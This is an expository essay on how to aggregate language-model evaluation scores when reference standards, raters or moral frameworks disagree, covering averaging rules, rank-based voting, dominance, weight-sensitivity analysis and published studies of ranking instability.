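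This is why *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) combines its four signals with a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean stayed at about 0.68 when one signal fell to zero, while a strict minimum would let one badly calibrated signal dominate. But the geometric mean can reverse a ranking when an evaluator applies it to error rates instead of accuracies. A has errors of 0 and 20 per cent, which give a geometric mean of 0, the best possible result. C has errors of 10 and 10 per cent, which give 10. The rule that favoured C for its balance now favours A for being perfect under one standard. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way.

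The median, or middle score, does the opposite and ignores outliers. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, uses the median mark of three judge models so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the result. If the marks are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, whereas the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. With reference standards, though, the one that differs from the rest may be right. Under P, Q and the earlier standard R, which mostly agreed with P, the medians are 98 for A, 82 for B and 90 for C. A leads B by 16 points, compared with about five under the average. If R was a light revision of P, the median makes the double counting worse.

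### Using ranks instead of scores

Another approach keeps only the order of the systems under each standard. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, accept that this discards information but argue that rankings are more reliable than scores. Accuracies often shift from one test set to another while the order of the models stays the same.

The Borda count gives a system one point for every rival it beats under each standard, and adds up the points. Mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a system beats, produces the same ranking if there are no ties. Under pairwise majority, system A beats system B if more standards rank A above B than B above A.

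The original three systems rank A, C, B under P and B, C, A under Q. Each system gets two Borda points, and every pairwise comparison is tied one to one, so both rules produce a three-way tie and give C no credit for balance.

Combining ranks instead of scores changes the result for systems W, X, Y and Z. The average put them in the same order as P did, which was W, X, Y, Z. Q ranks them Y, W, Z, X. The Borda count gives W five points, Y four, X two and Z one, so Y overtakes X. Ranks give every standard the same spread, which removes the extra influence that P had on the average. However, they also discard the size of each lead, so a lead of two points under Q counts as much as a lead of eight under P.

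Ranks can also hide a serious weakness. One of the invented countries in the wellbeing review had the worst score on both environmental measures. Most rules that used the scores placed it ninth or tenth of ten. The rules based on pairwise comparisons placed it sixth, because it beat many countries on the other three measures and the size of its losses on the environmental ones didn't count.

Pairwise majority may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three yes-or-no answer keys differ on six questions, and each key gives the minority answer on two of them. Three systems could then match the keys on the following numbers of these questions.

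| System | First key | Second key | Third key |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 5 |

F beats H under the first and second keys, H beats G under the first and third, and G beats F under the second and third. Majority rule therefore places F above H, H above G and G above F, which is called a Condorcet cycle. All three have the same average score.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, but a new entrant can change the order of systems already in it. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. A fourth model then enters and ranks just below model 2 on every task. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model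 2 leads by 19 to 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, which doesn't affect the order.) A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly worse copy of its own model.

### Arrow's theorem and the price of escaping it

These are examples of a general result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining the rankings of two or more voters over three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

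- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

With reference standards as voters and systems as candidates, pairwise majority fails the second condition, the Borda count fails the fourth, and adopting P's ranking fails the last. The theorem resembles List and Pettit's on combining judgments, but it concerns rankings of systems instead of answers to questions.

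The theorem doesn't apply to a mean of numerical scores, because the mean uses more than the rankings. It never produces a cycle, and a new entrant can't change the order of two existing systems. But the mean depends on the size of each lead, so it assumes that a point is worth the same under every standard. X is eight points ahead of Y under P and six behind under Q. The average puts X first, which is justified only if a point under Q is worth less than one and a third points under P, and the two rankings can't show whether it is.

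Zhang and Hardt point out that this assumption is doubtful for tasks, because a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another. It looks safer for answer keys, where a point under either P or Q is one question in 100, but someone who thinks Q is the better definition of the illness will still value a match with Q more.

### How often ranks cause trouble

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for these problems in the MMLU results from HELM, a public framework for evaluating language models. It treats each metric as a voter and each model as a candidate, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 gave more accurate and shorter answers than a Qwen model, the Qwen model gave more accurate and faster answers than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gave faster and shorter answers than GPT-4.

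They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition changed the order of two of the original 15. On world history, adding a less accurate Llama model dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The added model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus fell in the ranking on time.

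Both figures count a subject if the search found even one case, and the search for cycles could use any three of six metrics. A separate test using accuracy, time and length gives a better idea of how common cycles are. In that test, majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 81 per cent of 4,731 combinations of a subject and a set of models.

More importantly, the voters in the main examples are different qualities (accuracy, time and length), not answer keys. The study also includes results for three accuracy metrics that differ only in how strictly they match a reply to the reference answer. With these as voters, majority voting produced a coherent ranking in all 18,924 cases. This supports using majority voting to combine strict and lenient matching rules. It is weaker evidence about answer keys that contradict one another, which can produce a cycle like the one between F, G and H.

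Gordienko and colleagues identify three conditions that each guarantee a coherent majority ranking, given an odd number of voters for the first two:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be placed along a line so that each metric has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups such that every metric ranks one group entirely above or entirely below the other. Different metrics may prefer different groups.
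- **Near-agreement.** No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

An evaluator can check these conditions once she has the scores. If none holds, she can still check whether the majority ranking is coherent, or whether one system beats all the others. Failing that, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. In a collection of 80 datasets comparing seven classifiers on accuracy and two measures of speed, 40 had a coherent ranking and another 21 had one classifier that beat all the others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set. The method can't separate F, G and H, because the shortlist contains all three.

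Zhang and Hardt had earlier found that more diverse benchmarks are more sensitive to irrelevant changes, whether they use scores or ranks. They measured diversity by how differently a benchmark's tasks rank the models, and sensitivity by how far an irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it works like lowering the task's weight. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed.

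Diversity and sensitivity were correlated in both groups, at 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. In over half of the win-rate benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the ranking or more. These are worst cases, because the researchers used an algorithm to search for the most disruptive changes. Even so, an evaluator who adds a second standard because it disagrees with the first faces a dilemma, since greater disagreement makes her final ranking depend more on how she combines the two.

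### How hard it is to train to the top

Ranks may be harder to manipulate than means. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model into first place. It assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100 per cent and changes nothing else. Under the mean, the best strategy is to train on the tasks where the model scores lowest until the total gain closes the gap with the leader.

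The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Combining rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because the most a model can do on a task is beat every rival. Under the mean, raising a score from 30 to 100 adds 70 points to a model's total, however few rivals it overtakes. The advantage of mean win rate is less clear for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98 per cent of models under the mean, 0.49 per cent under mean win rate and 0.33 per cent under pairwise majority.

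The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer, since real training may raise scores only partly and may harm performance elsewhere. When answer keys conflict, some harm is unavoidable, because training a system towards P's answers lowers its score under Q. An evaluator therefore can't use the figures for separate tasks to judge how easily a developer could manipulate an average over P and Q.

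Anyone choosing a combining rule also has to weigh resistance to manipulation against other aims. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used metrics with different scales. In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, because win rates depended on which models were compared and were too sensitive to small score differences.

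## The case for reporting the range or the whole profile

Replacing win rates with mean scores changes the ranking but doesn't help readers who reject the new rule. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing each system's accuracy under every named standard. A clinic that uses the NICE criteria can then choose System B, and one that uses the American criteria can choose System A, without either having to accept the other's priorities.

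*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers shouldn't combine scores unless the problem itself supplies a way to do it, and should leave two systems unranked when the evidence doesn't show which is better. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023), which covers systems that suggest films, songs or products, is more moderate and keeps the mean as one summary among many.

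### From the mean to the item-level record

An evaluator can publish four levels of detail, each of which lets readers answer a question that the previous one didn't.

| Published | System A | System B | System C | Question that readers can now answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 | 90 | How well does the system do if every standard counts equally? |
| Mean and range | 90, range 20 | 90, range 20 | 90, range 0 | Does its score depend on the standard? |
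| Named profile | 100 under P, 80 under Q | 80 under P, 100 under Q | 90 under P, 90 under Q | How well does it do by one particular standard? |
| Item-level record | Every reply, with both keys | Every reply, with both keys | Every reply, with both keys | Which patients does it get wrong, and how would it do under a new standard? |

Ekstrand and colleagues object to relying on the mean because no user is the average user. Similarly, no clinic diagnoses patients by the average of two guidelines.

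Adding the range to the average still doesn't let readers distinguish A from B, because it doesn't show which score belongs to which standard. With three or more standards, readers can't even work out the individual scores.

Naming the column each score comes from solves this problem. Jung and colleagues show how much the names can matter in a case where the columns are types of prompt instead of answer keys. The ranking of models on home maintenance correlated at over 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the ranking on data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Someone choosing a model for that work from the overall ranking alone would have missed them.

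Different sets of replies can still produce the same profile. Suppose System J takes the same test as A, B and C, and scores 85 under P and 92 under Q. It may have answered every uncontested question correctly, declined three contested ones, and given P's answer on five and Q's on 12. Or it may have got one uncontested question wrong, declined one contested one, and given P's answer on six and Q's on 13. Only in the second case did J give a diagnosis that is wrong by both sets of criteria. The item-level record would show which case occurred, and a clinic with a third set of criteria could use it to re-mark J's replies.

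Individual items can also reveal faults in the test. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in the LMArena data that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The models' replies were often almost the same, but voters picked a winner 79 per cent of the time. These votes add noise to the ranking, and nobody could detect that noise from the scores alone.

Ekstrand and colleagues give an example in which the individual results change the decision. They compared a film recommender with a possible replacement on 1,500 users. The replacement's mean score was 0.061 against 0.057, a difference that was not statistically significant, and about 30 per cent of users got worse recommendations from it. However, most of the improvement went to women, whom the old system had served noticeably less well, and the gap narrowed again when they repeated the experiment with different samples. They concluded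 that the replacement deserved a trial, which a test of the mean alone might have ruled out.

### Conclusions that need no weights

Readers can draw some conclusions from a profile without choosing any weights. One system dominates another if it scores at least as well under every standard and better under at least one. Suppose that the first system's scores are a₁ to aₖ, the second's are b₁ to bₖ, and the weights w₁ to wₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. The difference between their weighted averages is

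$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j a_j-\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j b_j=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j(a_j-b_j)$$

If the first system dominates, no term on the right is negative, so the sum can't be negative and the first system is never behind, whatever the weights. It is strictly ahead if every weight is above zero.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, also prove the converse. If one system scores at least as high as another under every weighting, it must score at least as high on each standard, because some weightings put all the weight on a single standard. Comparing the systems one standard at a time is therefore enough to tell whether their ranking holds under every weighting.

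They also point out that this conclusion doesn't depend on how much a point is worth under each standard. An evaluator could double the scores under Q, or change them in any other way that preserves their order, and the same systems would dominate. This avoids the mean's problem of treating a point under P as equal to a point under Q. But the proof assumes the same weights for every question. If the weights vary between questions, a dominated system can rank higher, as in the example of Systems D and E.

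Dominance settles three of the six comparisons between the earlier systems W, X, Y and Z.

| System | Under P | Under Q | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 97 | 83 | X and Z |
| X | 89 | 79 | – |
| Y | 81 | 85 | Z |
| Z | 73 | 81 | – |

Someone who cares only about P and Q has no reason to choose X or Z for its accuracy. The choice between W and Y depends on the weights.

The number of comparisons dominance can settle depends on how well the standards agree. Foster, McGillivray and Seth examine this link in *Composite Indices* using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With two standards and no ties, dominance settles (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. For W, X, Y and Z, τ is 0, so dominance settles half the pairs. Adding a standard can only reduce the number of settled comparisons or leave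 it unchanged, because it is another test that a dominating system has to pass.

### The weight at which the order flips

When neither of two systems dominates, readers can calculate how much weight P needs for them to change places. A scores 100 under P and 80 under Q, while J scores 85 and 92. If P has weight w and Q has the rest, A's overall lead is

$$w(100-85)-(1-w)(92-80)=15w-12(1-w)$$

Setting this to zero gives w = 12/27, or about 0.44. In general, the weight at which the ranking flips is the second system's lead under Q divided by the sum of that lead and the first system's lead under P.

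With equal weights, A averages 90 and J averages 88.5, so a published ranking would put A first. But A's lead depends on the weights, and anyone who gives P less than the flip weight of 44 per cent should prefer J. The company whose customers mostly use the NICE criteria, for example, gave P 30 per cent, so A scores 86 and J scores 89.9.

Evaluators can do the same for a setting within a scoring rule. Ekstrand and colleagues scored their recommenders with a formula that assumes users look at suggestions in order, with a fixed chance of going on to the next one. The replacement scored higher when this chance was set at 0.8 (0.061 to 0.057) but lower when it was set at 0.5 (0.045 to 0.052). The order flipped at about 0.72, so a company that knows how far its customers scroll can tell which result applies to its customers.

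### Shares of admissible weightings

With more than two standards, many combinations of weights can produce a tie, so there is no single flip weight. An evaluator can instead report the share of acceptable weightings under which each system leads. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, measure how much of an "acceptable region" of weights supports a given winner or ranking.

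A computer can estimate these shares by drawing weights at random many times and ranking the systems each time. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes a method that also reports the average of the weights that put each option first. In a comparison of A and J, with all weights on P from 0 to 1 equally likely, A leads under 56 per cent of the weightings, and the average weight on P among them is 0.72. J leads under the other 44 per cent, where the average is 0.22. Readers can check which average is closer to the weight they would give P.

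The share of weightings in which a system leads depends on which standards are on the list, so it is not the probability that the system is the best. With only P and Q, A and B each lead in half of the weightings. Adding R raises A's share to 72 per cent if all combinations of the three weights are equally likely, even if R is only a light revision of P.

The share also depends on how the weights are drawn. In an example from Chen and Jagadish, one job candidate scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and another scores 99 and 89. The first leads unless aptitude has more than three-quarters of the weight, so if that weight is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, she leads in 75 per cent of draws. Chen and Jagadish instead treat each pair of weights as a direction on a graph and draw the angle evenly, which raises her share to about 80 per cent, though neither method is obviously right.

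Evaluators can also give some values a higher probability than others. Ekstrand and colleagues did this for their scrolling parameter, using a distribution that peaks at 0.8, which they chose purely for illustration. They concluded that the results favoured the replacement, but the distribution puts only about 54 per cent of the probability above the flip point of 0.72.

A system can have a share of zero without being a bad choice. When P and Q are the only standards, C scores 90 under any weights, and at least one of A and B scores 90 or more, so C never leads alone. Yet no system dominates C, and a buyer who wants the best guaranteed score would still choose it.

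Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component of an index. Because a weighted average changes linearly with its weights, the evaluator has to check only the corners of the permitted region to see whether A always beats B. With three standards and limits of 20 and 50 per cent, the corners are the six ways to assign weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A beats B at four of these corners and loses at the two where Q has 50 per cent, so their order isn't settled. If the maximum were 45 per cent, A would win at every corner.

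Seth and McGillivray exclude weightings that put all the weight on one component, on the grounds that an index of several things should reflect more than one of them. This makes sense for an index of health, education and income, but less sense for scores averaged across reference standards, since a clinic that follows one set of criteria gives that set all the weight.

Chen and Jagadish warn that a stable ranking is not necessarily the right one. They also think a simple share can be too crude, because it counts a swap between the last two places as much as a new winner. Their own measure gives partial credit to rankings close to the published one and lets users decide which changes matter most. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different languages, describes in words which parts of its ranking are stable. After 1,000 random changes to its weights, it calls the top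 languages and the lowest band robust, but individual ranks below a score of 50 only indicative.

### Leaving some systems unranked

Jansen and colleagues extend dominance to comparisons over several data sets. Suppose systems A and B take two equally important tests, each marked under standards P and Q. On the first test, A scores 95 under both standards and B scores 80. On the second, A scores 70 under both and B scores 75. Neither system is better on both tests, but A's 15-point lead on the first is larger than B's five-point lead on the second under both standards. If a larger lead on every standard is always worth at least as much as a smaller one, A comes out ahead however one values P against Q.

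In generalised stochastic dominance, Jansen and colleagues consider every way of assigning value to the scores that respects their order and, where the scale allows it, the size of the differences between them. One system dominates another if its expected value is at least as high under all of them. This method settles more comparisons than comparing systems column by column, but it assumes that a larger difference in score matters more than a smaller one. Someone who thinks falling from 75 to 70 makes a system unsafe might reasonably care more about those five points than about the 15 points between 80 and 95.

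The method leaves options unranked when neither dominates the other in this way. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) applies it to decoding strategies, the rules by which a language model picks each next word, and compares them with human writing on one automatic measure and two human ratings. The result is a group of options that no other option strictly dominates. This group usually has no single winner, which is a problem for someone who has to buy one system, but the result is still useful for ruling systems out.

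### Spread between standards and sampling error

A gap between two published scores can come from the choice of standard or from the choice of test questions. Sampling error is the variation from drawing a different set of similar questions. It shrinks as the test gets longer, and quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. The spread between standards doesn't shrink this way, because adding questions doesn't resolve the disagreements between them.

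Published results often give only point estimates, which are single figures with no indication of how much they might vary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools. Of 28 reports of results, 21 gave only point estimates, four gave some measure of variability for every result, and three gave one for only some results. An initial look at the studies found none that formally expressed uncertainty about matters such as which threshold for unfairness is right. The review covers one field, and its sample comes from an existing survey of that field, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

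Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed data on GritLM, a language model that ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names are associated with white or Black men. Under a common rule of thumb, a selection is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the other's. The researchers also tried a lower threshold of 66.6 per cent, based on statistical significance.

| Threshold | Share of cases classed as discriminatory | 95% confidence interval |
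|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55.41% | 54.11 to 56.70% |
| 66.6% | 20.72% | 19.67 to 21.75% |

The rankings are the same in both rows. Each confidence interval is less than three points wide, while the two estimates are almost 35 points apart, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of threshold. The average of the two estimates, about 38 per cent, is far from the result under either threshold.

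Wilson and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could express her uncertainty as a single interval from 19.67 to 56.70 per cent. This interval reflects the total uncertainty but doesn't show its cause, so a reader might assume that collecting more data would narrow it, when it would barely help. The two rows of the table are more useful because they show what someone would have to settle to get a precise answer.

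The same approach works for A and J. Suppose the item-level record shows that J got one uncontested question wrong and declined to answer one contested question. The standard errors below come from comparing the two systems' marks question by question.

| | Under P | Under Q | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| J | 85 | 92 | 88.5 |
| A's lead | 15 | −12 | 1.5 |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

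In this case, only the profile supports firm conclusions. A's lead under P and J's lead under Q are both more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A's lead in the average is much less secure. On each of the 13 contested questions where J's answer matched Q, both systems earned half a mark, so these questions don't affect the gap. The lead comes entirely from J's one mistake and one refusal, and another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

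*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a significance test for a form of dominance over several metrics at once. The test accounts for how the metrics vary together, which matters when the metrics are scores from different answer keys, because the keys are used to mark the same replies.

Breaking results down by subject makes each score less precise, since each subject has fewer questions. Jung and colleagues noticed that sorting prompts into more, smaller topics widened the confidence intervals. Breaking results down by standard doesn't reduce precision in this way, because each standard's key covers every question. However, a longer list of standards makes it more likely that a system will lead on at least one of them by luck.

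### Objections to ranges and profiles

The range never narrows when an evaluator adds a standard. Adding the earlier standard T to P and Q widens the ranges of A, B and C from 20, 20 and 0 to 30, 50 and 30. A careful evaluator who considers ten standards could therefore make a system look less reliable than a careless evaluator who considers two. Ranges are comparable only if they come from the same list of standards and the same questions.

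One poor standard can also set one end of the range alone, as T did for every system's minimum. A named profile reduces this problem because readers who distrust T can ignore its column. They can't remove T from a range, and they can remove it from an average only if they know its scores.

Critics can also say that a profile only moves the value judgement from the weights to the choice of standards, which is partly true. Leaving a standard out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and many readers won't notice that it is missing. Readers of a table with three versions of deontology and one of utilitarianism may also conclude that most moral theories favour a particular system, even if nobody adds up the columns. But the judgement is smaller than the one behind an average, since adding a column doesn't change the scores in the others. Publishing the replies also helps, because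 critics can then score them against any standard they think is missing.

Selective quotation is harder to prevent. A's developer can advertise a score of 100 under P, and B's developer can advertise 100 under Q. Both claims are true, but neither developer could make them if the evaluator had published only the average of 90. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger of "fishing" through many results for a favourable one, and recommend publishing a full account alongside any highlighted result, with the details in an appendix if space is short. An evaluator can also fix the list of standards in advance and ask people who quote one score to quote the whole row, but can't force them to.

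Detailed results may also make a reused test easier to exploit. Developers often submit many versions of a model to the same hidden test and keep the changes that seem to help, some of which fit only those particular questions. If the leaderboard publishes only new records on a single score, developers learn little about the hidden questions from most submissions. If readers can choose any weights, many more submissions can rank first under some set of weights, and developers learn more from each one.

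Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, in the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four collections of language-model tests. The attacks produced more false winners (first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones) when attackers saw every undominated profile than when they saw only new records for a single score.

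The attacks used tests with five to ten criteria and thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. For any fixed number of criteria, the required number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so an evaluator with two or three answer keys faces less risk than one with dozens. An evaluator can also choose to update the public profiles only when a submission is clearly better under some weighting, as in an algorithm that Allouah and Duchi propose. Publishing the item-level record requires more caution, because developers can train on any question they can see. She could publish it after retiring the questions, or give it only to auditors until then.

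## How far scores and rankings move when the standard or the weights change

Publishing a separate score for each standard is worthwhile only if the scores differ enough to change someone's decision. Researchers have tested this by marking the same answers against different keys, and by recalculating rankings with more weight on some groups of questions. Scores often change by several points. It is harder to tell whether the rankings change too, because many systems score so closely that a different sample of questions could also reorder them.

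### The same labels marked against two keys

Kulshreshtha and colleagues had two answer keys for 2,628 of the customer-service texts in their study of personal information. The benchmark's makers had released one as the official key, and expert reviewers had produced the other by relabelling the texts from scratch. The researchers treated the two annotators' original labels as the outputs of two systems and scored each set against both keys.

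The scores are F1, and a flagged stretch of text counts as correct only if its start, end and type all match the key.

| | Official key | Reviewers' key | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 | 3.23 to 6.27 |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 | 0.26 to 3.37 |
| First annotator's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 | 1.97 to 3.87 |

Changing the key lowered the first annotator's score by almost five points and eliminated a lead of 2.83 points. The ranking depends on the difference between the scores, so if both had fallen by five points, the first annotator would still have led by 2.83. Relaxing the matching rule affected both scores about equally. Under the official key, ignoring the type of information and checking only where it began and ended raised both scores by about two points and changed the lead from 2.83 to 2.72.

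The first annotator's score fell by 7.55 points in Hindi and 7.06 in Chinese, but by only 0.78 in Swedish, which could easily be chance. The ranking also changed in Hindi, where the first annotator led by 3.97 points under the official key and trailed by 1.30 under the reviewers' key. The 1.30-point gap isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the second annotator was better. The swing of 5.27 points is significant, even after correcting for 14 tests. In Polish the second annotator led under both keys.

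Much of this movement comes from a fault in the official key. It was identical to at least one annotator's labels on 94.9 per cent of the texts. By default, it kept the first annotator's version of unresolved disagreements, so scoring her against it partly meant comparing her labels with themselves. It therefore matched her labels exactly on 83.4 per cent of texts, and the second annotator's on 76.1 per cent. The reviewers' key matched each of them on about 70.5 per cent.

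Averaging the two keys would only have halved the bias, leaving the first annotator 1.36 points ahead. A small difference between the keys would not have shown that both were fair either, because exchanging keys reveals little when both favour the same annotator. In Swedish, the reviewers' key also matched the first annotator more often, by 71.3 to 66.0 per cent.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested whether the keys would still have disagreed about the ranking without the copying by checking the 135 texts on which the official key copied neither annotator. On those texts, the first annotator's lead changed by only 0.10 points between keys, but the confidence interval ran from −2.81 to 2.94. That range includes both no effect and one almost as large as the original, so the check doesn't show whether the disagreement depended on the copying.

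The researchers recommend publishing a "reference-sensitivity band" beside a benchmark's score. Theirs is 6.3 points, the upper end of the interval for the larger of the two overall changes. It is 3.4 points when calculated from the second annotator's labels, which the default didn't favour. The band applies only to this benchmark and isn't a threshold for significance. It shows how far one score moved, but someone choosing between two systems needs to know how far the lead moved, so the researchers recommend publishing that too.

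The benchmark's original scoring code had another problem. It reported scores under four matching rules, but the partial-match and exact-match scores were identical in all 24 sets of results because the code located answers by searching for an exact string. An equal-weight average over the four rules would have unintentionally given exact matching half the weight.

These figures come from human annotators who worked for the same company under the same guidelines. The study doesn't show whether two language models from different developers would differ more or less than these annotators in where they mark the end of a name.

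### Changing who does the marking

Changing the raters can reorder a ranking, just as changing the reference standard can. Kulshreshtha and colleagues cite *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026), which found that leaderboard orderings shifted more with the choice of rater than with the capability of the systems. The raters came from a single pool and chose which English replies they preferred.

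Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, analysed 1,302 recorded attempts by four AI agents to complete tasks on websites, taken from the AgentRewardBench collection. Experts labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and so did two automatic methods: a programmed check of the outcome and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first by the experts' labels, with a success rate of 33.9 per cent against 32.8 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came first by the judge model's labels. The judge overestimated success by 7.9 points overall, and the programmed check underestimated it by 8.6. Each reversed the order of only one of the six pairs of agents, because most of the error was common to all the agents.

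The winner does change on identical outputs, but this isn't a conflict between two defensible standards, because Huang treats the experts' labels as correct and the automatic ones as imperfect substitutes. Averaging the two would add the automatic labels' errors to the score. Huang instead used the attempts that had both kinds of label to learn how the judge's verdicts relate to the experts'. The corrected verdicts gave an average success rate of 27.8 per cent, the same as the experts' figure. The American and NICE criteria for ME/CFS can't be corrected against each other in this way, because neither is an imperfect substitute for the other.

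### Similar averages under five moral frameworks

The theory scenarios in *MOREBENCH* come closer to a conflict of standards. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy wrote a checklist based on one of the five frameworks, and a judge model marked the systems' reasoning against it. Two pairs of models had nearly equal averages. The last three rows of the table use the three groupings of the frameworks that an evaluator could defend by the principle of indifference.

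| | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 53.7 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 67.0 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 68.4 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 71.7 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 54.6 | 51.4 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| Kantian deontology | 68.2 | 67.6 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Average, five frameworks | 62.4 | 62.1 | 68.2 | 67.9 |
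| Average, four families | 62.9 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Average, consequences only or not | 64.6 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.3 |

Claude leads DeepSeek by 0.3 points on the plain average, although DeepSeek is 6.8 points ahead on contractarianism and Claude is 4.4 ahead on utilitarianism. Claude stays ahead whether the five frameworks count equally, the four families count equally, or utilitarianism gets half the weight. GPT-oss-120b leads GPT-5 under the first two weightings but trails it by almost two points under the third.

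With only 30 scenarios per framework, gaps this small could be due to chance. GPT-oss-120b's lead also calls for caution because it was the judge model. More importantly, each framework had its own scenarios, and the researchers told the models which framework to use, so a model that followed every instruction perfectly could score 100 in all five rows. The table therefore shows that models reason better within some theories than others, but not what happens when the same answer to a dilemma is right by Kant and wrong by Bentham.

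Whether the judge scored the reasoning or the final answers mattered far more for Claude and DeepSeek than the weights did. The scores above are for the reasoning the models produced before answering. When the judge scored the final answers instead, DeepSeek led under every framework, by 4.5 to 14.1 points, and averaged 75.3 against Claude's 64.8. But DeepSeek's answers were nearly twice as long, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist. Adjusting for length put Claude back in front, with 22.9 against DeepSeek's 14.8.

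### Benchmarks that no single score can match

In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design cheap tests that would reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks for 13 models. Each test had to give a model one score for coding, one for office work and one for reasoning. The benchmarks within a subject gave conflicting results, so no single score could have matched them all.

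The clearest case is a pair of coding benchmarks, ProgramBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. Six models had scores on both, and averaged 0.75 per cent on the first and 87.6 per cent on the second. If yₘ₁ and yₘ₂ are the two scores of model m, the single number with the smallest squared error is their midpoint, and the typical error that remains is

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac16\sum_{m=1}^{6}(y_{m1}-y_{m2})^2}=0.436$$

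The best compromise therefore differs from the score on each benchmark by about 44 points. A programmer who read that a model scores 44 per cent would expect mediocre performance on both, but the model nearly always fails one and usually passes the other.

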